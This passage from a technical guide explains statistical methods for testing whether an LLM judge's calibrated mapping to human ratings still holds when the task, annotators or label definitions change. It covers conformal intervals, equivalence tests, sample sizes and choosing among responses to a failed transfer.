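Uncertainty in the mapping also matters for confidence intervals. Intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true average in all 50 runs. Intervals that treated the fitted mapping as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the number of answers and labels. When Landesberg and Narayan added the mean residual and refitted the mapping on many random resamples of the data, the intervals contained the true average 93% to 99% of the time.

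### Intervals for single items

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the human rating of a single item, rather than for the average rating. The developer takes labelled items that played no part in fitting the mapping and sorts them by the absolute error of their predicted ratings. For 90% intervals with 99 labelled items, the margin is the 90th smallest error, and the interval for a new item is its predicted rating plus or minus that margin. If the new item comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad judge, though its intervals will be wide. The 90% is an average over all items, so the intervals may cover nearly every easy item and far fewer hard ones. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies conformal prediction to judges'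 ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, construct sets of plausible ratings for SummEval and use the size of each set to indicate how reliable the judge is on that item.

The guarantee can fail when the mix of items changes. Suppose 90% of the source answers are short and have an error of 0.1, and the other 10% are long and have an error of 0.4. A margin of 0.1 covers 90% of the source answers, but only 50% of a target set where half the answers are long. Importance weighting can fix this by giving each long answer a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each short one a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The margin that covers 90% of the weighted errors is then 0.4.

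Afrin and Shihab's experiment showed that such weights are difficult to compute from the full text, because a classifier can separate the two sets by wording unrelated to the judge's errors. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, from a workshop at ICML 2026, proposes Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, which reduces each text to a few features that explain the judge's errors and computes the weights from those features alone. The paper reports that when the evaluated model, the way it produced responses or the topic changed, this method's coverage was closer to the chosen level than that of other methods.

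*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage for an adapted version used to score a model's answers during training. On an artificial task with known rewards, intervals meant to cover 90% of the rewards covered 93% to 94% on average, depending on the training method. The intervals were 0.36 to 0.43 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so many would be too wide to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

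The method assumes that items with the same features have about the same distribution of human labels in the source and the target. A new annotator pool or label definition can violate this assumption without changing any item's features. If new annotators rated every answer lower on the same items, the intervals would not change.

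## Testing whether alignment is robust and deciding what to do

A developer has to test a mapping on human labels from a new setting to find out whether it still works there. Suppose a company has fitted a mapping to its staff's labels for chatbot replies to customers. It now wants to use the mapping for emails, for customers' own ratings, and under a new rule that a reply about a refund must state a date.

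### State the claim and the tolerated loss

The claim that a judge is aligned with people can be tested only if it specifies the judge and its prompt, the task, the annotators, the label definition, the measure of success and the largest acceptable loss. For example, the company could claim that when staff label emails under the old rules, the old mapping is at most 5 percentage points less accurate than a mapping refitted on emails.

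The mapping passes if the confidence interval for its loss lies entirely below 5 points. A statistically insignificant loss isn't enough, because even a large loss can be insignificant in a small sample. The company should choose the limit before it sees any results, or it may pick one because the mapping meets it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. The equivalent check for a mapping uses source items that weren't used to fit it.

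*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can replace one human annotator, allowing a limited loss of agreement. Unlike the earlier alternative annotator test, it doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. If the human alpha is $\alpha_h$, the swap may lower it by at most $0.1(1-\alpha_h)$. On SummEval, where the measured human alpha was 0.60, it may fall to 0.56. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if the loss stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

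With one standard prompt, 18 models used as judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The dataset mattered most. Every judge passed on CEBaB, for example, and none passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. Automatic prompt optimization didn't raise the pass rate. Choosing each judge's best prompting method afterwards raised the number of passes to 95, but some of these passes may be due to luck, because each judge had up to five chances.

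The test can also be too easy to pass. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. A judge can also pass on a mixed pool of annotators while disagreeing with a minority of them. To rule this out, a developer can run the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

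### Change one thing at a time

If the company tests the mapping on customers' ratings of emails under the new rule, and it fails, nobody will know why. Three simpler targets separate the possible causes:

- Staff label emails under the old rule, which changes only the task.
- Customers label the original chat replies under the old rule, which changes only the annotators.
- Staff label the original chat replies under the new rule, which changes only the definition.

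In the last two, the judge's scores stay exactly the same, so any change in the results must come from the labels.

Small differences in procedure, such as the second round for SummEval's experts, can spoil the comparison, so the company should give staff and customers the same form and the same number of rounds. Staff who have just used the old rule may also keep applying it out of habit. Randomly assigning half of them to each rule is safer.

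A test can support claims only about the factors it varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that data from one judge with one prompt can't show how results vary between judges. If the company may switch to another judge next year, the test should include several judges.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends having every combination of prompt and model rate every response. One can then estimate how much each prompt or model shifts all the scores up or down, and how much it reorders the responses. Only the shift is easy to correct with a mapping.

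### Split the data and freeze the mapping

Items from the same document should stay in the same set when the developer splits the data. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of its 100 articles, so a random split of the summaries would put nearly every article in both the fitting set and the test set. A fine-tuned judge could then do well on the test set by memorizing the articles. For the company, all replies from one customer's conversation belong in the same set.

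The company needs four sets: source items for fitting, source items for checking the fit, target items for refitting, and target items for the final test. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that LLM judge systems rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it.

The judge's prompt, the type of mapping and any decision threshold should be final before anyone looks at target labels. Otherwise, a developer may choose the version that scored best by luck. Suppose ten mappings are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 150 test items, the best score among them will be about 85% on average, so a developer who reports only that score will overstate the mapping's accuracy by about 5 points.

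### Compare the mapping with three alternatives

In a hypothetical test on emails, the company might get these results:

| Method | Accuracy on emails |
|---|---|
| Raw judge | 70% |
| Most common label for every email | 78% |
| Mapping from chat replies | 79% |
| Mapping refitted on emails | 86% |

The old mapping is 9 points better than the raw judge but hardly better than calling every email acceptable, so the gain is weak evidence of successful transfer. The refitted mapping shows that the judge's scores contain information that the old mapping doesn't use.

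If the refitted mapping gets as many labels as the old one had, comparing the two shows how much worse the old mapping performs because the setting changed. If it gets only the labels that the company would otherwise use to check the old mapping, the comparison shows whether checking is worthwhile. Afrin and Shihab made the second comparison, and a temperature fitted on 16 target labels did best.

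Developers often also compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and this comparison is easy to get wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested five judges on answers in eight Indian languages that three people had rated. The judges' ratings of whether an answer fulfilled its task had an average correlation of 0.52 with the mean of the three raters, while two individual raters had a correlation of 0.47 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the mean of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to predict. Against individual raters, the judges' correlation was only 0.42. A fair comparison holds out one rater and measures both that rater and the judge against the mean of the others.

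Measuring agreement between LLM judges can't replace comparing them with people. On linguistic acceptability, a more subjective criterion, the average correlation was 0.36 between judges and 0.36 between people, but only 0.21 between judges and people.

### Two tasks, two pools and two definitions

Testing on the three simple targets can miss failures that occur only when two things change together. To find them, the company can test every combination of task, annotators and rule. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes, measured in points of accuracy lost compared with a refitted mapping. The company tolerates a loss of up to 5 points.

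| Task | Annotators | Rule | Robust | Fails for customers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Staff | Old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | Staff | Old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat | Customers | Old | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Chat | Staff | New | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Email | Customers | Old | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Email | Staff | New | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Chat | Customers | New | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Email | Customers | New | 3 | 11 | 12 |

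Every loss in the "Robust" column is within the limit. In the next column, the four losses for customer labels average 10 points and the four for staff labels average 1.5, and the gap holds for every task and rule. The company could keep the mapping for staff labels and fit another for customer labels.

In the last column, the mapping passes all three simple tests, with losses of 1, 1 and 2 points, but fails badly on emails under the new rule. This could happen if most emails but few chats are about refunds, because the rule would then change many email labels and hardly any chat labels. The size of the interaction is the extra loss from the new rule on emails minus its extra loss on chats. For staff, that is $(11-1)-(2-0) = 8$ points.

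Averages would hide the cause by making it look as if emails and the new rule each cause a loss on their own. On average, emails lose 5 points more than chats, and the new rule loses 6 points more than the old one.

The loss in this table can be small even when the judge's labels are poor. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the new labels, as with SummEval's crowdworkers, refitting doesn't help, so the old mapping may lose little. The company should therefore report, for each of the eight cells, the accuracy itself and the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

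#### Why existing datasets can't fill the table

None of the transfer experiments described so far filled all eight cells, and public data would rarely allow it. Narayanan checked 13 judge-validation resources against eight criteria, including two identifiable annotator pools, shared items and separate labels for each pool. Only SummEval met the criteria closely enough to compare pools item by item. The WMT translation data allow pools to be compared only at the system level.

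ChaosNLI publishes how many people chose each label but not who they were. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 publish only the three most similar ratings out of up to five, which makes the annotators look more consistent than they were. In DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, all 123 raters rated every item, but a single model wrote all the responses, so the dataset can't be used for the variance-share diagnostic, which needs several systems.

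DICES could still be useful for testing whether a mapping transfers between pools, because that test doesn't need several systems. In an earlier analysis, Narayanan found that its demographic groups differ in where they set the threshold for safety rather than in which items they flag. If so, a new offset might be enough to transfer a mapping from one group to another. MultiPref, which Jha used, also has two pools but isn't among the 13.

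SummEval covers one task and one set of definitions, so a company that wants all eight cells will have to collect most of the labels itself.

### How many items the test needs

To compare two mappings, the company should run both on the same items. Items on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so only the discordant items matter, meaning those on which exactly one mapping is right. If their share is $q$ and the two accuracies are similar, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about

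$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

If two mappings are scored on the same items and exactly one of them is correct on 20% of those items, the confidence interval for their difference in accuracy is ±7 points with 150 items and ±3 with 800. Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If each mapping were scored on a separate set of 150 items and both were 80% accurate, the interval would be ±9 points.

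An interval of ±7 is too wide for a tolerated loss of 5. Even if the old mapping is exactly as good as the refitted one, 150 items give it only about a 40% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. For an 80% chance, the company needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 495$$

For a tolerated loss of 3 points, it needs about 1,370.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test, which seems to conflict with this. But they counted only judges that passed with 300 items, and many of those passed easily. In 49 of the 71 passes, swapping in the judge's label raised the annotators' agreement. Each item also needs at least three human labels, so 100 items require at least 300 labels.

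The crossed design needs more items. If each of the eight cells has its own 150 items, the average effect of changing the task, the annotators or the rule has an interval of about ±5 points, because it uses all eight cells. An interaction between two of these changes has an interval of ±10 points, so an 8-point interaction could be chance. Halving that interval takes four times as many items. In practice, the four cells for each task share the same items, which saves judge calls, but the interval then depends on how similar the four sets of labels are.

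Requiring the mapping to pass on all seven targets also makes passing harder. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one and the results are independent, it passes all seven 21% of the time ($0.8^7$). Raising the chance of passing all seven to 80% takes nearly 1,000 items per target. The company doesn't need to correct for multiple tests when it claims that the mapping works everywhere, because one failure would defeat the claim. It does need to correct when it singles out one cell as a failure, since seven independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies such a correction across all comparisons, including any the user might not have reported.

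#### Items from the same document count for less

These calculations assume independent items. If each document supplies $m$ items, and the differences between the mappings have a correlation of $\rho$ within a document, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If 800 summaries cover 50 articles, with 16 summaries each, a correlation of 0.1 within articles multiplies the variance by 2.5. The 800 summaries then give only as much information as 320 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±3 to ±5 points.

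Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

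### Report results by judge, task and pool

An average over many transfers can hide a task on which the mapping always fails. It can also look more precise than it is, because the same judges and tasks recur. Afrin and Shihab accounted for this repetition by resampling whole judges and whole tasks when computing their intervals. For source-fitted Platt scaling, the average change in Brier score was −0.052, with an interval from −0.149 to +0.005. So even with 448 transfers, they couldn't rule out that the method has no benefit on average.

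This kind of resampling doesn't work with two tasks and two pools. The company can make claims about chats and emails, but not about tasks in general. Even if a mapping worked on all eight randomly chosen tasks, it could still fail on up to 31% of all such tasks, because a mapping with that failure rate would work on all eight about 5% of the time ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$).

Comparing two systems by the judge's raw scores can be unsafe even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias towards one system can look significant. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, with fewer than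 100 items. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or human labels.

### A certificate that can only reject

Afrin and Shihab also offer a formal way to reject a mapping. It starts from their lower bound on the calibration error, which uses the accuracy gap between source and target. The true averages in that bound are unknown, so the certificate uses sample averages and allows for each of them to be wrong by up to

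$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled items, $K$ is the number of mappings tested together and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that any of the averages is further off than this. The certificate then states that the target calibration error of a mapping $g$ is at least

$$L(g) = |\hat\pi_t - \hat\pi_s| - |\hat\mu_t - \hat\mu_s| - |\hat\pi_s - \hat\mu_s| - 4\epsilon_s - 2\epsilon_t$$

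or zero if this is negative. $\hat\pi$ is the share of positive labels and $\hat\mu$ is the mapping's average prediction, in the source ($s$) or the target ($t$). The source averages appear four times in the formula and the target averages twice, hence the $4\epsilon_s$ and $2\epsilon_t$. If $L(g)$ is above the largest calibration error that the developer tolerates, the mapping has failed.

With few labels, $\epsilon$ is too large for the certificate to be useful. With six mappings and a risk of 5%, $\epsilon$ is 0.44 for 16 labels, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,266 labels. With 16 labels in each setting, the certificate subtracts $6\epsilon \approx 2.7$ from an accuracy gap that can't exceed 1, so it can never reject anything. It needs at least 114 labels in each setting before it can. In Afrin and Shihab's real data, $L(g)$ was zero in all 2,688 cases.

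Larger samples helped the certificate reject bad mappings, but only slowly. In populations simulated from the real records, with a tolerated error of 0.10, it rejected none of the bad mappings with 256 labels, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. Because 87% of the bad mappings still passed with 1,024 labels, passing is not a sufficient reason to approve a mapping.

The certificate is conservative, as the strict judge from the earlier examples shows. The judge's source mapping had a calibration error of 0.48 in the target, yet certifying an error above 0.10 would take about 800 labels in each setting. With 16 target labels, simply comparing the mapping's average prediction with the average label would give an interval of roughly ±0.2, narrow enough to reveal such a large error. The certificate's guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and for all six mappings at once, but a company with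 only a few dozen labels has better uses for them.

### Spending a small label budget

If the company has few labels, it can use them to refit the mapping or show some of them to the judge as examples. Refitting on too few labels can do harm. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested refitting on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, which people had rated for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. For each criterion, it fitted a linear correction to the scores of two fine-tuned judges. The table shows the correlation with human ratings on the remaining items.

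| Labelled items used for the correction | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

A single linear correction with a positive slope can't change a correlation. But these results pool four criteria, each with its own correction, so a badly estimated slope or offset on one can reorder the pooled scores. With 160 items, the correction helped one judge slightly and still didn't help the other.

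The judge that reached 0.184 with human-rated examples in its prompt was a similarly trained version of Sarvam-M. It saw only two or three examples, but it had already been trained on nearly 3,000 preference labels, so the comparison understates how much labeled data the result required. Without such training, examples raised the average correlation of three models from 0.08 to 0.12. Only Sarvam-M received both the training and the examples.

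Adding more judges is not a good substitute for human labels. On linguistic acceptability, the average of five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the mean of two raters, compared with 0.43 for the third rater. Extrapolating the trend suggests that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40.

#### Showing the judge annotations for the same prompt

Examples may help more if they concern the same situation as the item being judged. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies whether messages that AI agents send on a user's behalf leak private information or omit something the recipient needs. It collected 3,516 annotations, each with a written explanation, from 599 people. Every scenario has two reference responses, so a judge assessing one response can see what people said about the other.

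Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled both responses in 30 scenarios themselves, then compared four commercial judges' labels with their own. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa.

| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations for the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations for both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge, only the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

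The second row is the fair test, because in the third the judge can copy people's verdicts on the response it is judging. In the second row, agreement rose by about 0.09 for leaks and 0.08 for omissions, which brought the judges close to the annotators' majority label. But there were only 60 responses, and a single kappa of this size has an interval of roughly ±0.2.

On new responses from 12 model runs, annotations raised the judges' average agreement with each other about leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. Part of that increase could come from all the judges reading the same comments, so it is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels.

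This approach suits a company that tests each new chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, because it can pay for annotations once and reuse them whenever the responses change. The company could also replace staff's comments with customers' comments without retraining the judge, although Tamber and colleagues didn't test a change of annotators. The approach doesn't help with new questions from customers, because those have no annotations yet.

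#### Choosing which items to label

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having the judge score everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. Suppose a company receives equal numbers of chats and emails, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on chats and 0.4 on emails. To estimate average quality from 150 human labels, the company should use 50 on chats and 100 on emails. An even split would need 167 labels to be as precise, so the method saves few labels unless the judge's reliability varies a great deal. The company also has to give chats and emails equal weight in the average, because emails would otherwise count twice as much.

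### Matching the response to the failure

The right response depends on whether the annotators agree with each other, whether the judge still ranks items as they do, and whether its mapped scores are at the right level. It makes sense to check these in that order, because no judge can match labels that are mostly noise, and refitting the mapping can't fix a bad ranking. As a rough guide to ranking, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and too poor to use if it is below 0.2 (about 0.45).

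| Result on the target | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the loss lies within the limit | The judge makes the same errors as in the source | Keep the mapping |
| The interval includes both no loss and an unacceptable loss | The sample is too small | Collect more target labels |
| The judge ranks items well, but the mapped scores are too high or too low | The label frequencies, the annotators' strictness or the grade boundaries have changed | Refit the mapping, beginning with its offset or cutoffs |
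| The mapping fails only for one combination, such as emails under the new rule | Two changes interact | Refit for that combination and keep the mapping elsewhere |
| The raw judge beats both the old and the refitted mapping | The raw scores were already good, or there were too few labels for refitting | Use the raw scores |
| The judge ranks items in reverse | The judge misreads the scale | Rewrite the judge's instructions, then refit |
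| The judge ranks items well under the old definition and badly under the new one | The prompt leaves out the new criterion, or the judge doesn't notice it | Rewrite the judge's instructions and add rated examples; if that fails, collect labels for training |
| The judge ranks items badly for a new pool whose members agree with each other | The pool values other qualities, or its ratings miss the intended one | Check the ratings with the variance-share diagnostic, then collect new labels from the people whose opinion matters and retrain or replace the judge |
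| The annotators' alpha is below 0.2 | The definition is unclear or people's views differ widely | Rewrite the annotators' instructions and collect new labels |
| Single labels are unreliable, but the company needs only an average | The judge's errors have changed | Label a random sample of the target and correct the average |
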